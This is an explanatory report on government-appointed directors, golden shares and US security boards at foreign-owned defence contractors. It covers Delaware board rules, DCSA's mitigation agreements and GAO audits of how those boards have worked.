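# Government-appointed directors and golden shares in private companies for national security

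## How a government can hold power inside a private company

Government-appointed directors and golden shares let a state take part in a private company's decisions without running the company. A government-appointed director is a board member whom a government has the right to choose under a law, a contract or a share. A golden share (a "special share" in British documents) usually has no economic value but lets a government veto specified decisions or name a director. Governments have used both, and two similar legal devices, in companies whose products matter to national security: oil, satellites, telephone networks, steel, semiconductors and social media.

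### What boards and shareholders decide

How much power a golden share or an appointed director gives a government depends on company law. In the United States, the usual reference point is Delaware law. The practice guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes Delaware as a leading place of incorporation.

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders provide the capital but do not run the company, according to the law textbook on Open Casebook. The board of a large company does not manage it day to day either. Laster and Zeberkiewicz (2014), a judge and a practising lawyer in Delaware, write in *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* that the board ordinarily appoints the officers, approves long-term goals and monitors the company's performance.

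Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them by majority vote, with or without a reason. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that mergers, changes to the charter (the company's founding document) and the sale of substantially all its assets need approval first from the board and then from the shareholders. On most other matters, even an owner with a majority of the shares cannot reverse a board decision and can only replace the directors who made it.

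A company's charter can reserve a board seat by giving one class of shares the right to elect its own director. Only the holders of that class can then remove the director without cause. A government that holds the only share of such a class can therefore elect and remove a director without the other shareholders' approval.

### Four devices

The government itself chooses a government-appointed director. For a government-approved director, the company or its owner proposes a candidate, and an agency accepts or rejects them. The agency can block a candidate it distrusts but cannot install one of its own choosing. The outside directors at foreign-owned American defence contractors are government-approved.

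A golden share lets a government, as a shareholder, veto decisions on a set list, such as moving the company's headquarters, without having anyone on the board. It gives the government no say over other decisions and no power to initiate plans. Governments sometimes combine the veto with a board seat, as the US government did at U.S. Steel in 2025.

The most far-reaching method transfers the owner's votes to people acceptable to the government, while the owner keeps its investment. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors that handle classified information. Its *Mitigation Agreements* describes the American version of this method, in which three US citizens with security clearances vote the foreign owner's shares and sit on the board. The owner keeps legal title to the shares under a proxy agreement but transfers it to the trustees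 under a voting trust. Under either arrangement, a few drastic steps, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing, still require the owner's approval.

### One seat in seven

A company might have seven directors, six elected by ordinary shareholders and one named by the government. Under Delaware's default rules, four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. If all seven attend, the government's nominee is outvoted whenever the other six agree, and decides the outcome only when they split three to three. If only four attend, the nominee and one ally can block a motion, since two votes out of four are not a majority. The nominee can't prevent a quorum by staying away, because the other six are enough to form one.

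The nominee has one formal power that they can exercise alone. A board may act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically, so the nominee can force a meeting by refusing. The nominee can argue against the proposal there, but the majority can still outvote them. The majority can also avoid a full board meeting by delegating much of the board's authority to a committee, because the statute does not guarantee any particular director a committee seat. This is one reason to write committee seats into an agreement, as DCSA does with a special committee for classified and export-controlled work.

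A Delaware charter may also give one director more votes than another. If the government's nominee had seven votes and the other six directors had one each, the government would control every board decision. A narrower method is a list of actions that need the nominee's consent. The carmaker Porsche had such a list at Zync, a startup that made in-car entertainment software. Porsche held about 5 percent of the equity and named one of three directors, but Zync could not merge, amend its charter or issue most kinds of securities without that director's approval. According to Zync's complaint, the other two directors approved a rescue financing in August 2022, but Porsche's nominee would not act without instructions from his employer, and the deal fell through and the company shut down. Laster (2026) allowed the suit to proceed in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.* At that stage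 a judge has to take the complaint's allegations as true, so they remain unproven.

A nominee without special voting rights gains more from access to information than from a vote, because the other six directors can outvote the nominee but have no greater right to information. According to Laster and Zeberkiewicz, every director is entitled to proper notice of meetings, to attend and speak, and to have access to whatever the director needs to do the job, regardless of who appointed them. They quote Delaware judges who call the right to information "essentially unfettered in nature". It covers more than the papers management chooses to circulate, and generally includes legal advice given to the board. If the company refuses a director's request for records, it must prove that the director's purpose is improper.

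These rights can also delay a decision. In 2013 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, stopped Morgans Hotel Group from exchanging a Miami hotel for preferred stock and bonds after one of its directors sued. The board had approved the exchange on inadequate notice, with about 400 pages of documents to absorb. The judge allowed the directors to approve it again at a proper meeting, but only after they had time to read the documents and discuss the exchange.

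Two limits affect how much a government can learn through a director it nominates. First, the nominee may lack the technical knowledge to follow an engineer's presentation. Laster and Zeberkiewicz think a director has a fair case for bringing a technical expert along, though they found no clear Delaware decision on the point. Second, the nominee may not be allowed to pass on what they learn. Laster and Zeberkiewicz call it unsettled whether a director may share company information with the shareholder who chose them, and Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) counts sharing it to the company's detriment as a possible breach of duty. A government could therefore have a well-informed director who cannot lawfully report to it, unless a law or an agreement permits this.

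### Ways in

The simplest way for a government to gain power inside a private company is to buy shares. The shares give it votes, and with enough votes it can elect directors like any other investor.

A legislature can instead reserve board seats for government appointees by statute. When the US Congress created the satellite company Comsat, it specified in *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* that the company would be for-profit and not a government agency. *Public Law 91-3* gave Comsat fifteen directors, three of whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent.

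A government can also secure power by contract. Since 2024, Delaware's statute has expressly allowed a company to agree governance terms with its shareholders, including a right to appoint directors, so long as the terms fit its charter and state law. But the parties to a contract can renegotiate it. In *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco*, which the Delaware courts decided in April 2026, a shareholder agreement had given one class of investors a director and a list of protections. The ninth version of the agreement removed both. The court held that nothing in the earlier version prevented this, and noted that companies have also used mergers to extinguish such rights. A government that relies on a contract needs terms that cover amendment and merger, or it may lose its seat.

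The last way in is a condition on something the company needs, and in the United States two bodies of rules supply most of the occasions:

- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign acquisitions of US businesses for threats to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, usually in a contract known as a national security agreement, or refer the deal to the President, who may block it.
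- FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence over a US company that handles classified information. DCSA requires such a company to limit the foreign interest's power, by measures that run from a board resolution up to the transfer of the owner's votes.

### Why a government might want a seat

A rule has to describe the forbidden act before anyone commits it. In *Guilbeau*, Judge Laster observed that parties to a long contract cannot practically foresee and negotiate for everything that might happen, and regulators of a changing technology have much the same problem. An inspector can exercise judgment, but typically examines what the company has already done and has to know what to ask for. A director hears of a plan before the company carries it out, along with the alternatives that management rejected and the advice of the company's lawyers.

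The *Harvard Law Review* comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* makes a similar case for golden shares. It argues that conventional CFIUS agreements set fixed limits, while a discretionary veto lets the company try to persuade the government not to use it. That seems right, though the flexibility mostly benefits the government, because the company cannot know in advance which decisions will be vetoed. The comment also concedes that the prospect of continuing government involvement may deter some harmless acquisitions.

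The paper's other argument, that a golden share obliges the company to act loyally in the interest of the government as stockholder, is less convincing. A veto can keep a factory open, but it does not follow that the directors owe the government any loyalty, and Delaware law suggests they do not.

### The problem of two masters

Every director owes the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty. The standard objection to government-appointed directors is that nobody can owe that loyalty and also serve the state.

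In *Guilbeau* the investors argued that "their" director had an implied obligation to protect their class of shares and to vote against anything that harmed it, but the court rejected this. A director owes a duty to the company and to its stockholders as a single body of residual claimants (those who take what is left once the company has paid its debts), regardless of anyone's special rights. A contractual duty to one group would give the director two obligations that could easily diverge. A golden share without economic value carries no residual claim, so a government that holds one seems to be in a weaker position than those investors to demand a director's loyalty.

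Directors sometimes side against whoever nominated them. When the gas company Air Products was trying to take over its rival Airgas, it won three seats on the Airgas board. Its nominees questioned the other directors, looked at the figures, asked for their own lawyers and another financial adviser, and then joined the rest of the board in judging the Air Products offer too low.

A foreign customer might offer the seven-seat company a lawful and very profitable contract that the government's intelligence service dislikes. The nominee may vote against the sale if they believe the company would lose its export licences or government customers, because that is a judgment about the company's interests. But a nominee who thinks the sale would be good for the company and votes no because a ministry told them to has a serious problem under Delaware law.

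Directors can fairly safely consult the shareholders who appointed them. Mayer Brown describes a 2026 case in which a chief executive accused three outside directors of serving the sisters who had appointed them. The directors had consulted the sisters and considered their concerns but had used their own judgment in good faith, and the court upheld their actions. Instructions are dangerous for both the shareholder and the director. A shareholder that tells its nominee to do something it knows will harm the company risks liability for aiding the nominee's breach of duty, even if the nominee held a valid contractual veto. These cases concern private investors, and a government may have immunities that they lack, but its nominee might still have to defend the claim personally.

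The same difficulty arises in Canada as in Delaware, because a Canadian nominee owes the company the same duties as every other director, according to Davies' *Governance Insights 2025* (2025).

There are ways to reduce the conflict between a director's duty to the company and the interests of the investor or government that appointed them. Mayer Brown advises investors to hold a veto themselves, under a governance agreement, instead of giving it to their director. A golden share gives a government this kind of veto. Lawmakers can also change the duty. Delaware has public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. In July 2026, the Court of Chancery held that these directors need not seek the best available price for shareholders when the company is for sale (Richards, Layton & Finger, *Court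 of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs*, 2026). The legal scholar Simone Sepe, whom the *Guilbeau* opinion cites, would go further and let companies opt out of undivided loyalty by appointing directors who openly serve a sponsor.

The objection is therefore strong against a director who takes orders, but much weaker against one whose job is to watch, question and warn. It hardly applies to a veto that the government holds as a shareholder.

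### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who chooses? The power to pick a director, the power to refuse one and the power to remove one can lie in different hands.
2. To whom does the duty run? It may run to the company and all its shareholders, or a statute or agreement may add a duty to the state.
3. What does the person see? This covers board papers, committee work and technical detail, and also whether any of it may lawfully reach the government.
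4. What can the person stop? One vote in seven stops very little, and a consent right over new financing can stop a company altogether.
5. Who enforces? If the company ignores the director or breaks the agreement, somebody has to notice, have the standing to act, and be willing to use a remedy that the company fears.

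## How US security boards at foreign-owned defence contractors work

The United States lets foreign companies own firms that do classified work for its armed forces if the owner accepts limits on its control. Most of those limits operate through the firm's board. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) negotiates and supervises them under federal regulation 32 CFR 117.11. More than 600 contractor facilities were operating under such arrangements in 2022.

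The government approves, but does not appoint, the directors who protect its interest on these boards. The Federal Register's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2022), a notice about DCSA paperwork, states that DCSA "will designate" them, but this looks like loose drafting. The Federal Register's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2025) describes questionnaires for nominees and the officials who nominate them, which DCSA uses to decide whom to approve. Company filings and DCSA's template agreements also describe DCSA approving directors after they have been chosen.

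### What brings a company under the rules

A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a companion directive to federal agencies, the ability to influence the election of a single director can be enough.

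Foreign interests can also influence a company without owning shares, for example through a large loan or the company's dependence on foreign customers. DCSA may then ask the company to renegotiate the loan, find other customers or give an independent director specific oversight duties. Foreign ownership usually requires a formal agreement.

The company reports its foreign ties on a standard form and proposes a plan, which DCSA can accept, change or reject. A contractor must notify DCSA when it begins merger talks with a foreign buyer. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and DCSA may leave this clearance in force while the company negotiates in good faith, as long as no classified information is at risk. If the sale closes before DCSA has an acceptable plan and interim safeguards, DCSA invalidates the clearance. Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial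 Security Program* (2014), a manual for officials, the company then cannot receive new classified material or bid on new classified contracts. This is a severe penalty for a firm that depends on such contracts, and it explains why foreign owners accept terms that they would refuse from a private investor.

CFIUS may review the same acquisition in parallel, but its process is separate, and the security directors it requires at some companies serve under different agreements.

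### Five agreements

DCSA has five main instruments for foreign ownership, each of which leaves the owner with less power than the one before.

| Agreement | When DCSA uses it | Who sits on the board | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder cannot elect a director | The existing directors | Its shares and votes |
| Security Control Agreement (SCA) | The foreign shareholder has a right to a seat but does not control the company | At least one outside director, alongside the inside director | Its seat and a voice in the business |
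| Special Security Agreement (SSA) | The foreign owner controls the company | More outside directors than inside directors, plus cleared company officers | Its ownership rights and a minority of the seats |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner controls the company | Three proxy holders and the directors they elect; nobody from the owner | Legal title, the financial benefit and approval of a few major steps |
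| Voting trust | The foreign owner controls the company | Three trustees and the directors they elect; nobody from the owner | The financial benefit and approval of the same major steps |

DCSA's example of the first is a British citizen who owns 10 percent of a company and cannot appoint a director. Its example of the second is a Danish corporation whose 25 percent stake entitles it to a board seat. These percentages are only examples. Under the Department of Defense manual, officials should not treat such descriptions as fixed criteria. DCSA can also combine elements of different agreements.

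A board resolution changes very little. In it, the directors identify the foreign shareholder, record the size of the holding and certify that the shareholder can be denied access to classified information. They confirm each year that the resolution is still effective.

The SCA and the SSA differ mainly in how many outside directors they require. According to *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a set of slides by the agency's head of entity vetting, outside directors balance the inside directors under an SCA and must outnumber them under an SSA. Outside directors can outnumber inside directors without being a majority of the whole board, because company officers also have seats. The Department of Defense manual lets DCSA decide, based on the risks at each contractor, whether the outside directors should also have a majority.

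When a foreign owner controls the company, DCSA can choose between an SSA and one of the two arrangements that remove the owner's votes. Owners have good reason to prefer the SSA because it lets them keep running the business, but the company may lose access to the most sensitive work.

### National interest determinations

An SSA does not automatically open the way to what the rules call proscribed information. This covers five categories:

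- Top Secret information
- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods
- special access programmes, which have restrictions beyond the normal ones for their level
- communications security material, such as encryption keys
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material

Before a company under a special security agreement (SSA) can see proscribed information, the government must formally find that access is consistent with US national security. This finding is called a national interest determination. Under the 2014 manual, the agency awarding the contract made it, but under the current regulation, the agency responsible for the company's security oversight does. For three categories, the agency that controls the information must also agree: the Director of National Intelligence's office for compartmented information, the National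 Security Agency for communications security and the Department of Energy for Restricted Data. Each has 30 days to answer or ask for more information. A company can start work in one category while it waits for an answer on another.

A determination can cover a single contract or a whole programme, and it normally carries over when the contract or the SSA is renewed on the same terms. If the government cannot make a favourable finding, the eCFR directive requires the security agency to consider a different agreement or reassess the company's eligibility. A proxy agreement or voting trust needs no determination because the owner no longer controls the votes.

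Section 842 of Public Law 115-232, the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018, exempts contractors under an SSA from needing a determination if all their parent companies are in countries that US law counts as part of the US defence industrial base, including Britain, Canada and Australia. A British-owned contractor can qualify for Top Secret work under an SSA without a determination, while a contractor with a French or Italian parent needs either a determination or an agreement that takes away the parent's votes. Exempt contractors must still have the SSA and its outside directors.

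According to the Department of Defense manual, the department also cannot award a contract involving proscribed information to a company controlled by a foreign government unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate grants a waiver. A proxy agreement or voting trust also removes the need for this waiver.

### An outside director's work

An outside director's appointment starts with two questionnaires, one for the nominee and one for the nominating official. DCSA estimated in the 2025 Federal Register notice that it would receive 256 responses a year, each taking about 45 minutes. If every nomination produces one response to each questionnaire, that is about 128 candidates a year.

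The nominee has to be a US citizen living in the United States and "completely disinterested", which the eCFR text defines as having no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. The owner therefore cannot nominate one of its own retired executives or a former consultant to the American subsidiary. Service as an outside director does not count as prior involvement, so a director can serve a second term.

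The test covers only the director's past. A director who wants another term needs the owner to nominate them and DCSA to approve them, so they have a reason to keep both content.

DCSA also requires these directors to hold a personal security clearance at the same level as the company's. A director with only a Secret clearance could not oversee a Top Secret programme, because management could not lawfully show them the relevant papers.

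The Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board, handles most of the security work. Its members are the outside directors and the company officers who sit on the board and hold security clearances. The inside directors are not members. Under DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, outside directors are to attend quarterly meetings of both the board and the committee. The committee must ensure that the company safeguards classified information, investigates violations promptly and reports them to the authorities.

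The committee's main source of information is the facility security officer, the employee who runs the company's security programme day to day. The officer attends the committee's meetings as its principal adviser. Management selects the officer, but the committee's chair, who is not part of management, must approve the appointment and any replacement.

Much of the committee's business concerns detailed plans that DCSA has to approve:

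- The technology control plan sets out how the company keeps foreign employees and visitors away from information they may not see. It may require special badges, escorts and separate work areas.
- The electronic communications plan describes the company's networks and identifies which ones it shares with the parent. It covers firewalls, remote administration, monitoring and, where appropriate, separate email servers.
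- An affiliated operations plan covers services that the parent and the contractor provide to each other, such as payroll. The committee and DCSA both have to approve these services in advance.
- A facilities location plan deals with offices close to the parent's. The two companies generally cannot share an address.

The committee also controls visits. Under an SSA, it decides how much notice the parent's staff must give for a routine business visit. Under a proxy agreement, no visit by the parent counts as routine.

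The committee's chair sends DCSA a compliance report once a year. It must describe every breach of the agreement, accidental or deliberate, and what the company did about it. It also covers changes in security procedures, senior managers, directors and ownership. DCSA meets the committee at least annually to review the company's compliance and any problems with the arrangement. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, has examined how well this oversight works.

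These reporting duties spare outside directors a problem that ordinary nominee directors face in Delaware, where it is uncertain how much they may tell the shareholder who chose them. Outside directors must tell DCSA about known attempts to violate the agreement, and the company has accepted this as a condition of its clearance. The duty covers only security, export controls and compliance, so an outside director would still need to be careful about passing on other board information, such as the price the company plans to bid for a contract.

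### The 2018 white paper and what became binding

In 2018 DCSA was still called the Defense Security Service (DSS). Until then it had judged nominees mainly by a questionnaire and a résumé, and it wanted to know more about their experience and how much time they had. Its white paper *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) set out the changes it planned.

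The agency expected to reject anyone who already served on more than three other boards, unless there was a good reason not to. An approved director would have to tell the agency promptly about any new role taking more than 250 hours a year, or about five hours a week. The paper also suggested terms of no more than five years, with staggered end dates so that a company would not lose all its outside directors at once. Directors could serve repeated terms, and the agency would consider term limits case by case.

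Boards would have to evaluate their outside directors regularly, probably with a survey of the other board members. DSS planned to look at attendance, site visits, contact with the security officer and how readily the director raised concerns with the agency. New directors would complete basic training within 45 days of approval. DSS could rescind its approval of a director who could no longer do the job effectively, after giving the director, the company and the owner notice and a chance to respond.

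Most of the paper describes plans, with phrases such as "DSS expects" and "will likely be required". The manual it relied on has since become part of the Code of Federal Regulations, and section 117.11 now contains neither the limit of three other boards nor the 250-hour figure. It allows the security agency to consider how many boards a person serves on, how long they have served and other factors in its guidance. The companion directive in the eCFR is somewhat stricter, because nominees must be free of such obstacles to qualify, but it gives no number either. DCSA can therefore still refuse a nominee with five other board seats, but the regulation does not automatically disqualify that person.

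The same section has no general term limit, no duty to evaluate individual directors and no 45-day training deadline. It also has no procedure for rescinding approval, although it reserves the government's right to impose any safeguard it considers necessary. Five-year terms have a firmer basis in practice, since an SSA or proxy agreement expires after five years. DCSA adapts its agreements to each company, so it can make any of the 2018 proposals binding on a contractor by writing them into that contractor's agreement.

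Section 117.11 is stricter than the 2018 rules in one respect, because it has no exception for people who are not completely disinterested. The older manual let DSS approve such a person in advance and in writing, and the white paper allowed for this when the person's ties to the company were old or slight.

### Loyalty and removal

DCSA expects outside directors to protect the government's interests alongside their fiduciary duties to the company. In its guidelines, the Defense Security Service (2009) told them to "represent the national security interests of the United States". In a later list of responsibilities, DCSA uses milder language, asking them to act in the company's best interests in a way consistent with national security. The 2018 white paper acknowledges that these boards have to "serve multiple masters".

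ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide by a firm that sells compliance services, claims that a director's security duty prevails when it conflicts with their fiduciary duty. Section 117.11 contains no such general rule. Such a rule is usually unnecessary, because the company has signed the agreement and would risk its clearance by breaking it. A director who insists on compliance is therefore usually protecting the shareholders' investment too.

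Decisions are harder when either choice would comply with the agreement. If the parent wants to close a loss-making factory that supplies the military, an outside director, like any other nominee, needs a reason that concerns the company's own interests to oppose the closure. The white paper describes a different danger, that a board made up only of security experts might enforce every clause and let the business fail. The owner would then lose its investment and the government would lose a supplier.

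A director can resist pressure only if the owner cannot easily dismiss them. DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* allows the owner to remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The owner must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice, and the removal cannot take effect until there is a qualified successor.

Outside directors under an SSA can also be hard to remove for a less formal reason. Brower and Capito (2025), two lawyers who advise on these agreements, warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a director whom the owner tries to remove may complain to the government about improper foreign control. That possibility protects conscientious directors and probably some bad ones. DCSA's power to withdraw its approval of a director is then the more practical remedy, but the owner has to persuade the agency to use it.

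### One contractor under an SSA

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency describes a typical board under a Special Security Agreement as three outside directors, one or two cleared officers and one or two inside directors from the foreign parent. Under this arrangement, an American radar maker with a Secret-level clearance, wholly owned by a foreign company, would have a board of up to seven members.

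A majority on the seven-member board is four votes, so neither the parent's two inside directors nor the three outside directors can pass anything by themselves. When the two groups disagree, the votes of the two officers decide the outcome. If both officers side with the inside directors on the budget or a new commercial product, the parent wins by four votes to three. The officers may often see business questions the parent's way, since they work for a company it owns.

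The outside directors' voting power depends on the size of the board. With one officer and one inside director, the three outside directors hold a majority of the five seats. On a six-member board, they can block a motion by voting together but cannot pass one without other votes. A parent company that wants influence would therefore prefer the seven-member board, and DCSA has reason to look at how many seats the officers get.

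The two inside directors do not sit on the Government Security Committee. Its members are the three outside directors and two officers, so the outside directors can outvote the officers three to two.

The parent now proposes to move the radar maker's email onto the group's servers, to save money and make joint projects easier. An inside director presents the plan to the board. Both officers like it, and the board votes four to three in favour.

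That vote is not enough, because a shared email system would change the electronic communications plan and the parent would be providing a service that needs approval under an affiliated operations plan. The proposal goes to the committee, where the facility security officer explains who would administer the servers and what those people could read. Radar engineers often discuss export-controlled designs by email, and an administrator at the parent might have access to all of those emails. The outside directors vote against the proposal, and it fails by three votes to two.

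If they had approved it, DCSA could still have refused. If the parent switched the system over anyway, the radar maker would be in breach, the committee would have to report it, and the radar maker could lose its clearance.

The regulation allows some shared networks, but the communications plan has to show which networks the companies share and which they keep separate. The parent might get approval for a shared holiday-booking system, for example, while the radar maker keeps its own email server. Security staff would still have to check that the shared system gave no route into the protected one.

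### The same contractor under a proxy agreement

Now suppose the radar maker wants Top Secret work and chooses a proxy agreement to avoid needing a national interest determination. The three proxy holders elect the rest of the board, in this case the same two officers. The board then has five directors, none of them from the parent.

The parent has no vote on the board or in the election of its other members, but its approval remains necessary for a short list of decisions:

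- selling or disposing of the company's assets, or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging the company's shares or assets, or encumbering them in another way
- a merger, consolidation or reorganisation
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

The regulation permits an agreement to reserve these five matters to the owner, and DCSA includes all of them in its standard description. Reserving them protects the owner from losing its investment without its consent. The owner can veto these actions, but it cannot order a merger or sale that the proxy holders oppose. In this respect, a foreign owner under a proxy agreement has something like a golden share in its own company, while also receiving the profits.

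Email is not on the list of decisions that need the parent's approval. The parent can write to the proxy holders to explain why it wants a common system, as far as the law and the agreement allow them to consult each other, but it has no representative on the board to argue or vote for one. The proxy holders also have to keep the company able to operate independently of its owner, and it would be less independent if the parent could cut off its email by turning off a server. They therefore refuse the request, and the parent cannot remove them for doing so.

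If the proxy holders favoured the plan, they would still have to clear it with the Government Security Committee and DCSA, as under the SSA, so the email system would face much the same obstacles under either agreement. The agreements differ more on ordinary business. Under the SSA, the parent could win a vote on a new commercial product with the help of two officers, whereas the proxy agreement leaves that decision to directors whom the parent cannot instruct or easily remove.

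### Leonardo DRS

Leonardo DRS, an American defence electronics company whose majority owner is the Italian group Leonardo, operates under a proxy agreement. The US Department of Defense is a party to it, along with the company, the proxy holders, the Italian parent and the American holding company that owns the shares. On 30 December 2024 the holding company reappointed two proxy holders, Frances Townsend and Kenneth Krieg, effective 1 January 2025. Both had held senior posts in George W. Bush's administration. According to the company's filing, DCSA approved the appointments.

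The foreign side thus made the formal appointment, even under an agreement designed to exclude it from the company's management. Its choice was restricted, and it has little influence over the two directors after appointing them. According to another Leonardo DRS filing, the amended agreement forbids cutting a proxy holder's pay during their tenure, so the owner cannot use pay to punish an unwelcome decision. The company's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement* also contains provisions on indemnification, which protects proxy holders against legal costs and claims arising from their work.

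Proxy holders can have a large role in running such a company. Townsend, as chair of the board, signed Leonardo DRS's April 2026 letter to shareholders (Leonardo DRS, 2026). Unlike the radar maker in the example, Leonardo DRS has minority shareholders, so its directors must consider their interests as well as the Italian parent's interests and the agreement's requirements.

### The proposed extension to unclassified work

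These rules may soon also apply to companies without classified contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Defense published a proposed procurement rule in the Federal Register, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026), and took comments until 6 July. According to ISI Defense, the rule would require FOCI disclosure and mitigation for unclassified defence contracts worth more than $5 million and raise DCSA's caseload from about 2,000 a year to about 41,000. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says a contractor could come under FOCI because of, among other things, foreign directors or senior managers, significant foreign investors or material contracts with foreign parties.

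Many of the new cases might need only a board resolution or a change to a contract. But if one in a hundred of the additional 39,000 led to an SSA with three outside directors, DCSA would have 1,170 more nominees to vet. It currently expects 256 questionnaires a year, including those from the people who nominate directors.

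## What audits found at US security boards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited the American system of security boards several times since 1990. Its 1996 report is the most useful on the directors, because the auditors read board minutes and asked directors what they did. The 2005 and 2018 reports mostly concern the agency that supervises the contractors. That agency, now DCSA, was the Defense Investigative Service during the first two audits and the Defense Security Service (DSS) during the later two.

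### No known leaks in 1990

Until 1984, a foreign owner generally had to hand control of a cleared American subsidiary to US trustees or proxy holders. A military command could make an exception if it certified that it needed the product and took full responsibility for security, but this happened perhaps 12 times in 30 years. In March 1984, after a British company rejected both the trustee and proxy arrangements, the Department of Defense approved the first special security agreement (SSA). By November 1989 there were 20 SSAs, 20 proxy agreements and 8 voting trusts, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), a statement to a congressional committee. The companies with SSAs held 327 classified contracts and subcontracts, and some worked on the stealth bomber.

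GAO interviewed current and former officials and analysed about half of the SSA files. The security officials it spoke to knew of no leak of classified information under an SSA. Even so, those in the Defense Investigative Service and the armed services generally thought the policy inadequate. Some objected that the foreign owner kept seats on the board, and that the American directors and employees owed their positions to that owner. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense disagreed. They thought SSAs protected information as well as the alternatives did, and that unreasonably strict terms could deprive the United States of access to foreign technology.

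GAO's only findings about the directors were that several had earlier dealings with the American subsidiary, apparently against the rules, and that directors did not have to file financial disclosure statements. Its other criticisms were of the government. Temporary safeguards for newly acquired companies were meant to last 120 days but sometimes lasted a year or more. Companies won new classified contracts in the meantime, which weakened the government's position in negotiating a permanent agreement. In one case, an armed service's files showed that several American firms could do the work, but the SSA went ahead anyway.

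### Fourteen contractors

By August 1994, 54 companies were under these arrangements: 33 with SSAs, 15 with proxy agreements and 6 with voting trusts. They held 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. For *Defense Industrial Security* (1996), GAO auditors examined 13 of these companies and another that had a one-off agreement. They reviewed board minutes, visitor logs, telephone bills and inspection reports, and interviewed managers, security staff and directors. They chose the companies partly for the sensitivity of their work, so the results cannot be generalized to all 54.

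The report treats voting trustees, proxy holders and outside directors as one group. These government-approved overseers appeared to be actively involved in both management and security at only two of the 14 companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. Most saw their job as making sure that the company had security policies, and did not check whether anyone followed them. They usually attended four meetings a year and were paid between $1,500 and $75,000 annually.

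At one company under a proxy agreement, the three proxy holders met twice a year, and only one of them sat on the board. The board had not met in person for four years and did little except elect the company's officers by telephone. The foreign parent picked the chief executive, and the proxy holders confirmed the choice after asking the parent about the candidate's background.

The overseers also paid little attention to contact between the companies and their owners, which was often extensive. One SSA company recorded 236 visits in a year, lasting about seven days on average, so four or five would have been under way on a typical day. A proxy company logged 1,912 telephone contacts with its owner's representatives in a year. Other companies had much less contact, including an SSA company that recorded only 44 visits.

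The rules at the time required a trustee, proxy holder or outside director to approve each visit. In most of the companies, they approved only senior managers' visits and left engineers' visits to the facility security officer. Some of these officers were security professionals, but others were secretaries, and many lacked the technical knowledge to judge what a visitor could safely discuss. Most post-visit reports contained little more than names and the title of a programme. GAO considered this a serious gap because engineers know far more about a company's technology than senior managers do.

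The better directors approved every visit themselves, interviewed some of the engineers afterwards and questioned business terms that tied the company too closely to its parent. A 1993 survey by the Defense Investigative Service and the Defense Intelligence Agency similarly found that directors who had their own ways of checking did better than those who relied on management.

### What the directors stopped and what they missed

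In one case outside directors made a clear difference. The security officer at an SSA company wanted a new security procedure, but the company's president overruled the officer. The officer went to the outside directors, who agreed and required the company to adopt the procedure. They let the owner's side believe the idea had come from the directors, which protected the officer. This worked because the officer trusted the directors enough to complain to them.

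Proxy holders at another company reported a problem to the agency themselves. The parent had limited the company to selling electronic equipment and services to the US government, and the company said it needed other business to survive. The proxy holders negotiated with the parent, which agreed to apply the restriction more flexibly, case by case, without changing the written terms.

Elsewhere, foreign owners had more influence than the agreements were supposed to allow. One parent regularly reviewed the strategic plan and budget of a company under a proxy agreement. It rejected at least one plan and said it would keep objecting until the plan included more collaboration with the parent. The agency learned of this from an anonymous allegation. Another proxy company had borrowed more from its owner than the company was worth, and one of its proxy holders thought it would probably have closed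 without the loans. Although proxy holders can outvote an owner on everything except the reserved decisions, an owner that can bankrupt the company by calling in a loan can still put pressure on them.

At one SSA company, the owners dismissed two successive presidents, who were also directors. The first said he was dismissed for trying to enforce the SSA. The second complained that the owners had not told the outside directors in advance. The owners blamed poor business results, and the outside directors agreed. The report does not settle who was right. None of the six SSAs the auditors reviewed required the agency to approve the removal of a director, although the department's new standard text did.

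GAO did not try to find out whether classified information had leaked, but it came across one case in which a foreign employee of a parent company could see export-controlled material while helping with computing for the B-2 bomber. The American company had not obtained an export licence.

### Directors with other interests

At four companies, some of the overseers appeared to have conflicts of interest. In the worst case, a proxy holder had earlier been a director of a joint venture with the foreign owners and had concealed this from the agency. The agency concluded that he was ineligible, but he stayed. He was also the company's part-time chief executive, and for the two roles he received about $272,000 a year for an average of eight days' work a month, compared with a proxy holder's stipend of $50,000.

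When the agency investigated possible violations at the same company, the proxy holders cited their fiduciary duty and refused to let investigators interview employees without company supervision. A senior Pentagon official replied that the refusal broke the company's security agreement. This is an example of the two-masters problem, although the refusal hardly served the company either, since it put the company's clearance at risk.

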